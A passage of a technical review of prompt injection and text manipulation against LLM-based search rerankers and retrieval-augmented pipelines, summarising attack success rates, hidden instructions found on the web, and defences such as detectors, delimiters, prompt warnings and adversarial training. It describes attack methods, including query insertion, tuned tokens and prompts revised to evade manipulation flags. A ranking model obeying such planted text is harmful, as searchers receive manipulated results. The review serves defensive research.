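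These figures describe a worst case. The attacker has to know which candidates are irrelevant and control all of them, which Yin and colleagues call unlikely in practice. They also chose setwise ranking because it had looked the most susceptible in the first set of tests. One successful page does much less damage. If the top ten documents all have the same grade and an irrelevant page takes first place, the others move down one and the tenth drops out. DCG loses the first position's weight, which is 1 out of a total of 4.54, so nDCG@10 falls from 1 to 0.78. This is still far above 0.140, although the searcher gets worse results and the page's owner benefits greatly.

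The set-up also gives the instruction to bad documents only. If good documents carried it too, much of the advantage would disappear. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured this with ten résumés that a model ranked together. When the résumés were equally good and one contained an instruction, that résumé rose by an average of 4.1 places with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 2.4 with GPT-4o-mini. With DeepSeek, the gain shrank as more résumés included one and approached zero once about 80% did. In a pointwise system, text that adds the same amount to every margin leaves the order unchanged.

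Weaker candidates gained the most when no other candidate cheated. When only one résumé in a mixed pool contained an instruction, DeepSeek-V3.2 raised it by an average of 6.5 places if it was a weaker résumé and 2.0 if it was a stronger one. Baxi and colleagues conclude that differences in quality limit the effect of manipulation on average. Their DeepSeek results for instructions don't show this, although the stronger résumés had less room to rise.

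### Why Flan-T5 held up

Flan-T5 is the main exception, with the injected instruction succeeding in only 3.2% of trials for Flan-T5-Large and 3.3% for Flan-T5-XL, averaged over both attacks and both positions in pairwise and setwise ranking. In the same settings, it succeeded in 70% of trials for Qwen3-0.6B, 56% for Qwen3-1.7B and 46% for Gemma-3-4B. Even the 3% may overstate the instruction's effect, because neither study reports a control with harmless text, and any insertion could change a few close decisions. The listwise result isn't evidence of resistance, because Flan-T5 couldn't produce a valid list even without an attack.

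Yin and colleagues attribute the resistance mainly to the encoder-decoder design. An encoder reads the whole prompt in both directions, which they think reduces the influence of the text that comes last. They add that T5's pre-training, in which the model fills in missing stretches of text, may have trained it to detect passages that don't fit.

This account has several problems. Attacks on Flan-T5 succeeded more often with the instruction at the end (7.3% against 0.1% for Flan-T5-Large in setwise task replacement), so the last words seem to have less influence, but still some. The design also doesn't isolate the document, because every word in the document can still affect how the encoder represents the operator's request. MonoT5 has the same architecture and was still affected by repeated prompt words.

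The clearest counterexample to Flan-T5's resistance is in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* (Raina, Liusie and Gales, 2024), which used Flan-T5-XL to grade summaries from 1 to 5. Adding four words found by an automated search raised the average overall score from 3.73 to 4.74. The study tested optimised phrases rather than instructions, and the model judged quality rather than relevance. Flan-T5's resistance may therefore be specific to instructions that people write.

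Training is at least as plausible an explanation. The decoder-only models learned to act on requests in conversation, while Flan-T5 learned from a large collection of set tasks, most with short answers. It may therefore be less likely to act on a second request in its input. The Qwen3 results fit this explanation. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which activates a tenth of its parameters for each token, was about as vulnerable as the dense Qwen3-32B (85% against 84% on average), and the two share much of their training. But Flan-T5 is the only encoder-decoder family in the study, so the effects of architecture and training can't be separated. Testing a chat-trained encoder-decoder model would help separate them.

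Flan-T5's ordinary ranking quality is evidence against the explanation that it is too weak to follow the injected instruction. Flan-T5-XL scored 0.695 without an attack, the same as Llama-3.1-8B, so it follows a ranking prompt well. Weakness better explains the result for Gemma-3-1B, which was also hard to attack but scored only 0.233 without an attack, less than half of BM25's score. The results don't exclude a narrower limit in Flan-T5. It may manage a familiar kind of task, such as choosing the best of four passages, yet fail on an unfamiliar instruction of several lines. Its failure to write a list in the required format suggests some limit of this sort.

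*Prompt Injection as an Emerging Threat* (2025) lists Flan-T5-Large among models that remained partly vulnerable in tasks such as summarisation and translation. This is only slight evidence against a general immunity to prompt injection, because the paper counts four models but names only three.

Some Flan-T5 rankings improved under attack. Flan-T5-Large rose from 0.660 to 0.685 with the instruction at the start. Only irrelevant documents contained the instruction, so a model that scores such text as slightly off-topic will rank those documents lower.

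### What changes when the model sees one document

A pointwise reranker judges one document at a time, so an injected instruction to pick one document over others doesn't apply. For task replacement, an attacker would have to rewrite the instruction around the labels, guessing whether the model answers yes or no, true or false, or with a grade. Criteria redefinition needs no such change, because every relevance prompt depends on some idea of what "relevant" means.

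Reading the score from label tokens gives a little extra protection against injected instructions. Suppose a passage has probabilities of 0.60 for "yes" and 0.20 for "no", and an instruction cuts both to a tenth by making the model likely to write something else. The margin between their log-probabilities is still ln 3 = 1.10, so the document keeps its rank. With peak likelihood, which uses the raw log-probability of the top label, the score would fall from −0.51 to −2.81 and the attack would backfire. To raise the document's rank, an instruction therefore has to make the favourable label more likely relative to the others.

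Injected text can change a document's relevance score even when the model's answer is restricted to a few labels, because the model computes the label probabilities after reading that text. The attack doesn't have to make the model write anything unusual, so someone who sees only the output can't distinguish a successful attack from a high score given to a relevant document.

Pointwise scoring can also be more sensitive to injected instructions than the success rates suggest. A pairwise test detects an instruction's effect only if the model reverses its choice. But an instruction that raises a document's margin of "yes" over "no" can move it up a pointwise ranking even if the model still answers "no". Flan-T5's low success rates therefore don't show that its pointwise scores would remain unchanged.

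In the only direct comparison of the two formats, comparing two texts was more resistant to manipulation than scoring each one alone. Raina and colleagues optimised a separate phrase for comparisons, but it raised Flan-T5-XL's preference for the altered summary only from 50.0% to 51.3%. They suggest that a phrase must work against every possible rival to succeed in comparisons, while it needs to exploit only a single weakness to raise an isolated score. Scoring texts in isolation therefore does not in itself protect against manipulation. The advantage of comparisons may not extend to injected instructions, which almost always succeeded in comparisons on large models.

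The type of pointwise score probably matters too. With query likelihood, the model doesn't output a verdict, so an instruction about the verdict has no obvious way to change the score. There is little reason to expect rerankers such as monoT5 to follow requests, since they began as plain language models and were trained only to produce two labels. They may still be vulnerable, because *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that even models without instruction tuning tended to follow commands, which it attributes to the tutorials in their pre-training data. Qwen3-Reranker is a greater concern in principle because it is trained to attend to an instruction field, but its modest scores on FollowIR suggest that it doesn't follow even the operator's instructions very closely.

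### Direct measurements on single documents

No published study appears to test instruction injection on a pointwise reranker. Parry and colleagues injected words from the prompt, and Tamber and Lin injected queries and unrelated sentences. The closest measurements come from tests on relevance judges, and those results conflict.

Alaofi and colleagues took random words and real but irrelevant passages, and added a sentence at the start of each saying that the passage deserved the top grade. The larger models, apart from Cohere's Command-R+, gave every random passage a 0 and made only small errors on the real ones. Most models did better on this test than when the passage contained the query. Smaller models did worse than larger ones, the reverse of the pattern in comparative reranking. Some of their results are incomplete, and about half of Claude 3 Haiku's answers on random passages were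 unusable.

Vo and colleagues found much larger effects when they tested instructions on newer models. An English instruction raised the share of passages that GPT-OSS-20B overestimated from 22% to 69%, and the share for Qwen3-32B from 26% to 54%. Adding the query had much smaller effects. Underestimates, already rare, fell to zero, as one would expect if the instruction pushed nearly all grades up.

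Translating the injected instruction weakened its effect more on GPT-OSS-20B than on Qwen3-32B. GPT-OSS-20B overestimated the relevance of 21% of passages with the Irish instruction and 18% with the Swahili one, no more than without an attack, but 38% with the Russian one. Qwen3-32B overestimated 62% with the Russian instruction, more than with the English one, and at least 31% in every language.

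Several differences between the studies could explain the conflict. Alaofi and colleagues inserted a claim about the passage, while Vo and colleagues used different models and inserted instructions based on a public competition in misleading model judges. Alaofi and colleagues also tested only worthless passages, whereas Vo and colleagues altered passages across the grades, including some that were nearly good enough for a higher one. With GPT-4o, inserted queries also worked best on partly relevant passages. The larger effects are probably the better guide for current open models, but two models are a small sample for estimating a general rate.

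Neither study's results can be converted directly into changes in rank. An overestimated passage may have gone from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 3, and only a 3 would put it level with the best answers. A reranker that sorts by expected grade would also respond to changes too small to alter the written grade.

Screening one résumé against one job is a related single-document task. In *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models label each candidate as no match, a potential match or a strong match, and counted an attack as successful if it raised the label. They tested instructions, invisible keywords, invented experience and text that altered the job requirements. Success rates exceeded 80% for some types of attack, but that figure isn't specific to instructions.

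No one seems to have measured how injected instructions affect reasoning rerankers. In the models that Chen and colleagues trained, the software reads the label after the written reasoning, so an injected instruction can affect the score by shaping the reasoning or by influencing the label directly. Reasoning might also help the model resist the instruction, if it recognises the instruction as out of place and writes that down before answering. GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-32B can both reason before they answer, but Vo and colleagues don't report the settings they used, so we can't tell from their results whether reasoning makes the models more or less vulnerable.

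### Newer models and real authors

The ranking experiments mostly used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be harder to redirect. *RAISED* (2026) chose Qwen3.8-27B as a test case because injected instructions had low success rates against it on two AI agent benchmarks, even without a defence. But progress isn't steady. In *INFUSE* (2026), another agent benchmark, attacks compromised 26.3% of runs with GPT-5, 12.6% with GPT-5.4 and 8.4% with the smaller GPT-5-Nano.

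Results from agents may also overstate how well rerankers resist planted instructions. An agent that obeys one typically does something its user didn't ask for, such as sending a file, and developers train against that. A reranker that obeys one still gives an ordinary answer to the question it was asked, so the same training may not prevent it.

Document authors don't seem to rely much on instructions. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) examined hidden text in real résumés from two datasets. In 90.5% and 95.7% of the manipulated résumés, the hidden text was extra data, such as skills or phrases from the job requirements, rather than a command to the model. Screening software often matches keywords before a language model reads the résumé, so added data can help at both stages. BM25 is a similar first stage for web pages.

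## Whether injected text survives the full search pipeline

Most experiments on injected text give the altered page directly to the reranker. In a working search engine, software must first extract the page's text, often split it into passages, and retrieve the passage containing the injected text from among millions. In retrieval-augmented generation, where a language model writes an answer from the top results, that model must also use the passage for the injected text to affect the answer.

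Suppose the first stage returns an altered page with probability 0.4. If it does, the reranker puts the page in the top five with probability 0.5, and the answering model uses a top-five page with probability 0.5. The attack then succeeds with probability 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.10. Testing the answering model alone would give a success rate of 0.5 for the same attack.

### Extracting the text of a page

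A reranker gets the text that extraction software keeps from a page, which can include words that no reader sees. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) found 15,387 instructions to AI systems on 11,722 web pages. About 70% were in places that browsers never display, such as code comments, structured data for search engines and the HTTP headers that a server sends with a page. The headers alone held more than half. An extractor that keeps only the body text removes most of these hidden instructions.

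Text hidden by styling is harder to remove. It may be tiny, the same colour as the background or covered by something else, and a program that only strips HTML tags keeps it. Only 281 of the 2,703 instructions hidden this way used the settings that switch an element off, so an extractor that drops switched-off elements would still keep most of the others.

Khodayari and colleagues then took 100 of the instructions and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. The models followed the instructions in 3.9% of trials when given plain text, 1.1% when given either the full HTML or a structured snapshot of the displayed page, and 0.2% when given the server's raw response. The researchers attribute the higher rate for plain text to the loss of markup that shows an instruction was hidden. The low rates for HTML and raw responses are partly misleading because 20.3% and 25.8% of those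 trials, respectively, ended in errors, which the researchers attribute to inputs too long for some models.

Rerankers usually receive plain text, the format in which models followed injected instructions most often. The 3.9% is also a share of all 100 instructions, so if stripping the tags removed some of them, the models followed a larger share of those they received. But summarising a page is a different task from judging its relevance, and many of these instructions were unrelated to ranking, such as requests for random numbers.

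Two programs can extract different text from the same PDF. *PhantomLint* reports that pdftotext, a common extraction program, doesn't extract text placed outside a page's visible area, but that ChatGPT still read it. A system that indexes a PDF with one program and gives the original file to its answering model could therefore pass on text that its reranker never scored. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) describes altered fonts that show a reader different characters from the ones software extracts.

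### Splitting, retrieval and cut-offs

Many systems index short passages instead of whole pages, which can strengthen or weaken an injection. A 20-word insertion is 1% of a 2,000-word page but 10% of a 200-word passage. However, that passage has to match the query without help from a good answer elsewhere on the page. A passage boundary can also cut an instruction in two, although overlapping passages make this less likely. If the system searches passages but gives the answering model the whole page, a clean passage can get the page retrieved, and the model then receives the injected text too. The pipeline experiments below did not test splitting pages into passages.

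First-stage retrieval also uses the altered text. With BM25, added words lower a page's rank unless they match the query. An embedding model turns the whole passage into one list of numbers, and unrelated text can make that list less similar to the query's.

A token limit removes the end of a long document, where injected instructions often worked best on comparative rerankers. The pipeline also shortens the list of documents, typically passing only the top few to the answering model.

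### Seven attacks followed from retrieval to answer

*Can It Reach the Generator?* (May 2026) measures these losses in product search. BM25 or an embedding model retrieves ten Amazon products, Qwen3-8B reorders them in a listwise prompt, and the same model recommends three of the top five. For 200 queries per retriever, the researchers altered the product the reranker had placed tenth, rebuilt the index and reran the whole pipeline. Before the change, each of these products reached the reranker but not the recommendation step.

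The tests covered seven kinds of injected text. One was a fixed instruction that redefines relevance, taken from Qian and colleagues. A language model wrote three others and revised them after seeing the target system's output. The last three were short strings of tokens tuned with access to the model's weights. The table averages results over the two retrievers. Its last column gives the result when the altered product was guaranteed tenth place among the reranker's candidates, so that retrieval could not remove it.

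| Injected text | Still retrieved | In the reranker's top five | Recommended | Recommended, place guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed instruction | 59.3% | 20.5% | 14.8% | 43.5% |
| Model-written, in the form of reasoning | 94.8% | 67.5% | 53.5% | 49.5% |
| Model-written, in the form of a review | 92.3% | 61.3% | 46.8% | 55.0% |
| Model-written, found by a branching search | 88.3% | 43.0% | 40.3% | 56.8% |
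| Tuned tokens (SRP) | 76.8% | 4.8% | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| Tuned tokens (RAF) | 76.8% | 4.0% | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| Tuned tokens (STS) | 71.3% | 2.3% | 0.8% | 1.3% |

The fixed instruction lost about 41 percentage points at retrieval and another 39 at reranking. The researchers attribute the retrieval loss to the instruction diluting the product's description. Text written as reasoning lost only 5 points at retrieval because it repeats the query. It did slightly better in the full pipeline than when the product was guaranteed a place among the reranker's candidates.

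Tuned tokens succeeded in only 1% to 2% of trials even when they were guaranteed to reach the answering model. The pipeline therefore doesn't explain their failure, although the paper concludes that they fail before reaching that model.

The answering model did little to filter out products with injected text. It recommended three of the five products it received, so picking at random would include any given product 60% of the time. Of the products that reached it, the model recommended 72% of those with the fixed instruction and 94% of those with text from the branching search.

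The loss at retrieval would probably be smaller in a system that reranks 100 candidates. With BM25, half of the products with the fixed instruction left the top ten, but the whole group's average position was about 11th, so most of those that left can't have fallen far. The starting position also matters. When the altered product originally ranked sixth instead of tenth, the fixed instruction succeeded in 29.0% of trials and the text written as reasoning succeeded in 69.5%.

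In a separate test with a fixed set of ten candidates, reranking them before the answering model read them raised the attacks' average success rate by 16.5 points, and cutting the list to five then lowered it by only 4.6 points. The reranker was listwise and built on a model that readily follows injected instructions, so the result may not apply to pointwise reranking. Real shops also use ratings and sales figures, which are harder to fake than a description.

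### Why separate success rates don't multiply

The opening example multiplies correctly only because each probability applies to pages that passed the stage before:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{top five} \mid \text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{used} \mid \text{top five})$$

Multiplying success rates from separate tests doesn't reliably predict the success rate of the full pipeline. With BM25, 50.5% of the products with the fixed instruction stayed in the top ten, and 65.0% reached the top five when guaranteed a place. Multiplying these rates predicts 33%, but the full pipeline's rate was 15.5%. The calculation can also give too low a figure. For text in the form of reasoning and the embedding retriever, it predicts 64%, but the measured rate was 72.5%.

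Query terms that help a page get retrieved can also raise its score with the reranker. Retrieval also affects which products the reranker receives, and in what order.

Candidate order affects a listwise reranker. Moving products with the fixed instruction from sixth to tenth place in the reranker's input raised the share that reached its top three from 31.2% to 66.2%. The guaranteed place was tenth, but products that survive real retrieval can be anywhere in the list, which probably explains part of the gap between 33% and 15.5%. The answering model instead favoured altered products that came earlier. Order can't affect a pointwise reranker's scores, but the shared wording would still link those scores to retrieval.

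### Poisoned passages against pointwise rerankers

No published study appears to follow injected text through a pipeline with a prompted pointwise reranker. The closest is *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, in which Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned much smaller pointwise rerankers, MiniLM and ELECTRA, on ordinary questions and passages.

The attacker adds new passages to the collection so that the system gives a chosen false answer to a particular question. The researchers added five such passages for each of 500 questions. An embedding model retrieved 100 candidates, the reranker kept five, and a language model answered from those. An attack succeeded if the false answer appeared in the first sentence of the model's response. The table gives success rates for Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, with Llama 3 8B as the answering model.

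| Poisoned passages | No reranker | MiniLM | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to give the false answer | 67.2% | 2.4% | 4.6% |
| Claim that the correct answer is outdated | 85.8% | 3.0% | 7.0% |
| The question, then text supporting the false answer | 72.6% | 34.8% | 31.6% |
| The question, then a confident, focused false paragraph | 91.8% | 63.0% | 66.8% |
| The same paragraph, tuned against a reranker | 82.2% | 72.2% | 71.0% |

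The MiniLM reranker removed almost all the instruction passages from the top five, reducing their share of places from 75.6% to 0.08% (2 of 2,500). Even the 2.4% success rate probably overstates their effect. On MS MARCO questions, no instruction passages got past MiniLM, but the measured success rate was still 4.8%, so the measured rate is a few per cent even when no attack reaches the model.

This seems to contradict *Can It Reach the Generator?*, where reranking made attacks more successful. The type of reranker is one likely cause of the difference, since a small model trained only to score relevance probably won't follow a command.

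The researchers also appended the target question to every candidate before reranking. This cancelled the advantage of the many poisoned passages that open with the question so that the retriever finds them. The drop in the table therefore combines the effects of the reranker and this extra step. An ordinary pipeline doesn't include the step, and Tamber and Lin's results with inserted queries suggest that the reranker alone would protect less.

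Fluent false paragraphs got through far more often, as one would expect, since a passage that answers the question directly looks relevant even if it is false. Their success rate against MiniLM fell from 76.4% with 40 competing candidates to 63.0% with 100. It fell further, to 40.8%, when BM25 replaced the embedding model.

The answering model also made a large difference. Given the same retrieved passages, Vicuna-7B repeated the false answer for 74.8% of questions and Qwen2.5-14B for 46.8%. Allowing an attacker five planted passages per question is also generous. With only one passage, the tuned version succeeded for 58.6% of Natural Questions queries and 31.6% of MS MARCO queries.

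### Passages tuned against a ranker

Methods that tune text against a ranker differ in the access they need. RAF requires the model's weights and adjusts up to 30 tokens. *Can It Reach the Generator?* tuned RAF on the same Qwen3-8B model that it then attacked. Although this is the most favourable case for the attack, RAF reached the recommendations in only 2% of trials.

Creating the tuned paragraphs in the table above also requires access to the reranker's weights. Tuning changed about 1% of their characters on average. Yang and colleagues describe the paragraphs as natural and readable, but the examples they print contain misspellings and stray symbols that most readers would notice.

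They also report strong transfer to other rerankers, but their results suggest that an attacker without access to the target reranker gains almost everything from how the paragraphs are written and very little from tuning them against a different reranker. On MS MARCO, paragraphs tuned against ELECTRA succeeded 39.4% of the time against MiniLM, compared with 40.6% for untuned ones. Paragraphs tuned against MiniLM succeeded 51.4% of the time against ELECTRA, compared with 51.2% for untuned ones. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several documents, tuned paragraphs did slightly worse than untuned ones in both directions.

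CRAFT, the method in *Led to Mislead*, needs only the order of the ranker's results. It trains a language model to write a sentence of about 20 tokens that hints at the query's topic without answering the query. The paper states that CRAFT needs no access to the ranker after training, but its procedure for new documents still tries several sentences on the ranker and keeps the best.

CRAFT transfers better than the character edits, but its effect weakens as the target ranker becomes less like the one it was trained on. The table shows the share of altered passages that reached the top ten, for the stronger of CRAFT's two versions on MS MARCO.

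| Ranker | Originally 51st to 100th | Originally 996th to 1,000th |
|---|---|---|
| MiniLM (used in training) | 44.5% | 22.2% |
| ELECTRA | 43.1% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 27.6% | 4.6% |
| RankZephyr (listwise) | 19.0% | 5.6% |

The injected sentences read fairly naturally by automatic measures. In the training examples for mid-ranked passages, perplexity, which is higher when a language model predicts a text less well, rose only from 37.6 to 41.9. The sentences worked best at the start of a passage, where a token limit would rarely remove them. These tests give the altered passage directly to the ranker, so they don't measure whether retrieval would have dropped it.

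### Hidden text on the public web

Website owners already address AI systems in hidden text, but the documented cases don't show that this works on search engines. Khodayari and colleagues scanned 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found instructions to AI systems on 9,676 pages, or about 8 in a million. They searched only for known phrases, so the true number is higher. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, about two thirds already contained such instructions then.

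Few of these instructions are meant to influence what people find. Across all its sources, the study classifies 1,521 of the 15,387 as reputation manipulation, such as promoting a product or demanding a positive review. One site accounts for 541 of those, all telling AI systems to treat its pages as the authoritative source on a topic. Far more are meant to disrupt automated readers or stop them from reusing content.

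Google scanned the same archive and described its findings in April 2026. Some businesses had added text telling AI assistants to recommend them over competitors, and one elaborate example seemed to come from an automated search-optimisation tool. Most of what Google found looked like pranks or experiments by individual site owners. Detections in its malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. That category covers data theft and destructive commands, and Google lists search optimisation separately, so the rise is weak evidence that attempts at promotion are growing.

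Security companies have also published cases, including Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* and a Forcepoint report, which Help Net Security describes in *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Outside the web, *PhantomLint* (2025) notes that many academic papers contained prompts in white text.

Neither Google nor Khodayari and colleagues tested whether a live search engine ranked any of these pages higher. Both scanned for explicit commands, which did much worse in the laboratory pipelines than fluent text written to match the query. A page with such fluent text looks like ordinary marketing, so a search for suspicious phrases would miss it.

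## Defences and what they cost

Retrieval already drops some altered pages. An operator can protect the reranker from the rest by cleaning the text, screening it for tampering, marking where it begins and ends in the prompt, training the reranker to ignore injected content, or combining the reranker's score with another. Researchers have tested only some of these defences on pointwise rerankers, and none stops every kind of injected content.

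### Cleaning the page

The easiest defence is to remove text that visitors to a web page can't see, such as comments in the page's code. This removes many of the hidden instructions on the web but leaves visible text unchanged.

*MINE* (2026) describes a stricter filter. It keeps only the spans of retrieved text most relevant to the query, and penalises selections whose meanings are widely scattered. It needs no examples of attacks, so it isn't tied to one style of instruction. It protects models that write answers, but no published test seems to cover pointwise rerankers.

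The filter's effect on a reranker would probably depend on the attack. An instruction about how to grade has little to do with a query about fleas, so the filter should remove it. But an inserted copy of the query is the most relevant span on the page. The filter would keep it and might delete the unrelated text around it, which could raise the page's score.

Filtering an advert out of a good passage before scoring could even help the advertiser. The reranker would rank the passage as highly as if the advert had never been added, but visitors would still see the advert. Filtering makes more sense when the passage then goes to a language model that receives only the cleaned text.

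Paraphrasing is another form of cleaning. *PARSE* (2026), a paper on defending AI agents in professional fields, reports that paraphrasing works well on test sets where the injected text has distinctive phrasing, but also rewrites legitimate authoritative language. Paraphrasing also adds a lot of computation to reranking, because a model would have to rewrite all 100 candidates for each query, or the whole collection in advance, whereas scoring needs only one prediction per document.

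### Detecting altered passages

Tamber and Lin trained two classifiers to recognise passages with injected content. Both started from ModernBERT-base, a recent relative of BERT, and were trained on equal numbers of clean and altered MS MARCO passages. The altered passages contained injected queries, key terms or unrelated sentences. The classifiers differed only in the unrelated sentences used, which were random MS MARCO sentences for one and hateful sentences from ToxiGen for the other.

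The table gives the classifier's error rates in per cent. "False alarms" are clean passages it flagged, and the other columns show the altered passages it missed.

| Collection | Trained on random sentences: false alarms | Missed queries | Missed random sentences | Trained on hateful sentences: false alarms | Missed queries | Missed random sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC 2019 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 26.3 |
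| Climate-FEVER | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 10.2 | 18.2 |
| FiQA | 3.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 12.6 | 3.0 | 12.9 |
| SciFact | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 11.6 | 12.2 |
| TREC-COVID | 1.4 | 0.2 | 8.9 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 23.7 |

Both classifiers had trouble with unfamiliar subjects. On TREC-COVID, the one trained on random sentences missed 8.9% of random sentences and 12.7% of hateful ones. The one trained on hateful sentences flagged an eighth of FiQA's clean passages, perhaps because these come from forums where people use coarse language. It also missed far more inserted queries than the other classifier on SciFact and Climate-FEVER, although both were trained on the same kinds of query injection. Changing one part of the training data can therefore weaken detection of a different attack.

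Tamber and Lin conclude that detection remains difficult, although their first classifier missed at most 2.2% of any kind of altered passage outside TREC-COVID. But the test favoured the classifier, because the inserted text was not reworded to fit the passage and the random sentences came from the same source as those in training. An advert worked smoothly into the text would be harder to detect.

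Detectors for injected instructions also depend on their training. *Can It Reach the Generator?* found no off-the-shelf defence that worked against all its attacks. However, a version of Prompt Guard, a small classifier for injected instructions, reached an F1 of 97.3% after fine-tuning on a small set of attack examples. *PARSE* points out that safety classifiers such as Llama Guard look for harmful content, so they miss text that resembles ordinary professional writing.

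When a detector's rule is known, document authors can also write text to pass it. *ShieldRAG* (2026) accepts a document only if a score based on BM25 lies between −1.5 and 2.0. Its robustness test uses a language model to rewrite a document so that it matches the question better while its score stays within that range.

All these detectors run separately from the reranker, so an operator could put one in front of a pointwise system without changing the reranker. However, the experiments measure detection, not ranking quality after the flagged pages are removed.

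### Why most flagged pages are clean

Suppose 1 page in 1,000 contains injected content, and a detector catches 90% of these pages but also flags 1% of clean ones. Among 100,000 pages, it would flag 90 of the 100 pages with injected content and 999 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only about 8% of the 1,089 flagged pages would contain injected content.

In general, if $\pi$ is the share of altered pages, $r$ the share of these that the detector catches and $f$ the share of clean pages that it flags, the share of flags that are correct is

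$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

When altered pages are rare, the false alarm rate matters much more than the catch rate. Catching every altered page in the example would raise the share of correct flags only to 9%. To make half of all flags correct, the operator would have to cut the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.09%.

The real share of altered pages may be far lower than 1 in 1,000 for some attacks. The scan of Common Crawl found explicit instructions to AI systems on about 8 pages in a million. At that rate, the same detector would flag about 1,400 clean pages for every altered one.

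Tamber and Lin's first classifier flagged about 106,000 of MS MARCO's passages, or 1.2%. A few may be spam, but an operator who deleted them all would lose many good answers. A classifier with a high F1 can have the same problem. Prompt Guard scored an F1 of 97.3%. If half the test documents were attacks, and precision and recall were equal, its false alarm rate would be about 2.7%. If 1 page in 1,000 were altered, fewer than 4% of its flags would then be correct.

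It may be better to screen only pages that are more likely to have been altered, such as those the reranker moved from near the bottom of the list into the top ten. If 1 in 20 of these were altered, about 83% of the pages flagged by the detector in the example would be altered ones. An operator could also lower a flagged page's score instead of deleting the page, so that a false alarm does less harm.

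### Delimiters and warnings

Prompt changes need no training and add almost no computation. *PARSE* describes two. Spotlighting puts special delimiters around retrieved text so the model can distinguish it from the operator's instructions. Sandwich prompting repeats the operator's request after the text.

Delimiters and spotlighting can help only when the model would otherwise mistake the document for an instruction. *PARSE* finds spotlighting useful against obvious commands but not against text that imitates ordinary document content. An inserted query or advert gives no command, so marking the document's boundaries does not help. An attacker can also copy a fixed delimiter into a document, although an operator can make this harder by choosing a random one for each request.

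No published study seems to have tested delimiters or repeated requests on pointwise rerankers. If a reranker was trained on one template, either method would change the input format it learned, which could worsen its ordinary rankings.

A warning in the prompt can cover more than commands. Tamber and Lin added two rules to the prompt of their GPT-4o relevance judge. The first required a score of 0 for passages with harmful or malicious content irrelevant to the query. The second prohibited a score of 3 for passages that include completely random or unrelated content. The table shows the results for TREC 2019, averaged over positions and numbers of insertions.

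| Prompt | Random sentence: graded 3 | Random sentence: graded 2 or 3 | Hateful sentence: graded 3 | Hateful sentence: graded 2 or 3 | Mean error against human grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 42.5% | 96.6% | 24.0% | 76.9% | 0.563 |
| With the two rules | 9.8% | 89.5% | 0.9% | 16.9% | 0.637 |

Tamber and Lin say that success rates arguably remain high. But for random sentences, the 89.5% mostly complies with the prompt, because the second rule forbids only a grade of 3. The clear failures are the 9.8% that still received a 3. In a reranker that sorts by these grades, an altered passage would usually rank below clean passages graded 3 but above everything graded 1 or 0.

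The rules reduce agreement with human assessors. The mean error rose by 0.074 of a grade on the 2019 queries and by 0.103 on the 2020 ones. This might not harm the ranking, since grading every passage more strictly can leave the order unchanged. But the ranking would suffer if the rules lowered the grades of only some good passages. An nDCG@10 score on clean passages would distinguish the two cases, but Tamber and Lin report only the error in the grades.

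A warning is still necessary even when the model reasons carefully. In an example from Tamber and colleagues, GPT-5.1 with high reasoning effort and the standard prompt gave a score of 3 to a passage that opened with a violent, irrelevant command.

*E-GEO* tested a prompt warning in product search that instructed the reranker to move manipulative descriptions down and list them as questionable. Across 14 kinds of manipulation and five models, descriptions that the models flagged more often also tended to fall further in the ranking. GPT-5 and Claude flagged most of the attacks, while Gemini, DeepSeek and Llama flagged fewer.

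The keyword-stuffed descriptions mentioned earlier were part of this test, so the warning may partly explain their losses. A reranker without a warning might penalise repetition less.

*E-GEO* then used a language model to revise four of the rewriting prompts so that the descriptions they produced would rank higher without being flagged. Across the 20 combinations of prompt and model, the average flag rate fell by 60 percentage points and the average change in rank improved by 2.2 places. One prompt originally asked for extreme superlatives, and all five models flagged every description it produced. After revision, they flagged fewer than 8%, and the average change in rank with GPT-5 went from a loss of 4.14 places to a gain of 0.52.

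The revised prompts specified a neutral, factual tone. *E-GEO* takes this as a sign that, with the warning in place, products rise in the ranking because their descriptions improve. That is plausible for honest sellers, but a false claim can also be written in a neutral tone, and a model that sees only the description can't check it. These rerankers compared products in a list, so the results apply only indirectly to pointwise scoring.

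### Training the reranker on altered documents

The best evidence for a defence on pointwise rerankers comes from Tamber and colleagues. They gave Qwen3-0.6B a new output layer that produces a single score, then trained it on queries from four datasets, pairing each query with one relevant passage and seven irrelevant ones. The basic loss was contrastive, like the one used for Gaggle.

To this they added a penalty for being misled. For each passage $d$, the software makes an altered version $d'$, for example by inserting an unrelated sentence, and the model pays a squared hinge penalty if the altered version scores higher:

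$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} + w\,\max\big(0,\; s(q,d') - s(q,d)\big)^2$$

The weight $w$ sets the strength of the penalty during training. If the clean passage scores 2.0 and the altered one 2.5, the penalty before weighting is 0.25. If the altered passage scores 3.0, the penalty is 1, and if it scores 1.7, the penalty is 0. The model therefore learns not to raise a passage's score because of the addition, but training gives it no incentive to lower the score.

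For query injection, the software alters only irrelevant passages, and the penalty applies when one of them outscores the relevant passage for the same query. Inserting the query can still raise an irrelevant passage's score without penalty, as long as that score stays below the relevant passage's.

The researchers compared this with four other kinds of training. Two applied the same hinge penalty to edited text, one with random changes to characters and words and the other with token swaps chosen using the model's gradients (a method called HotFlip). The third, PGD, added small harmful changes to the numbers that represent each token inside the model. The fourth taught the model to give paraphrases similar scores. A combined version used everything except paraphrasing.

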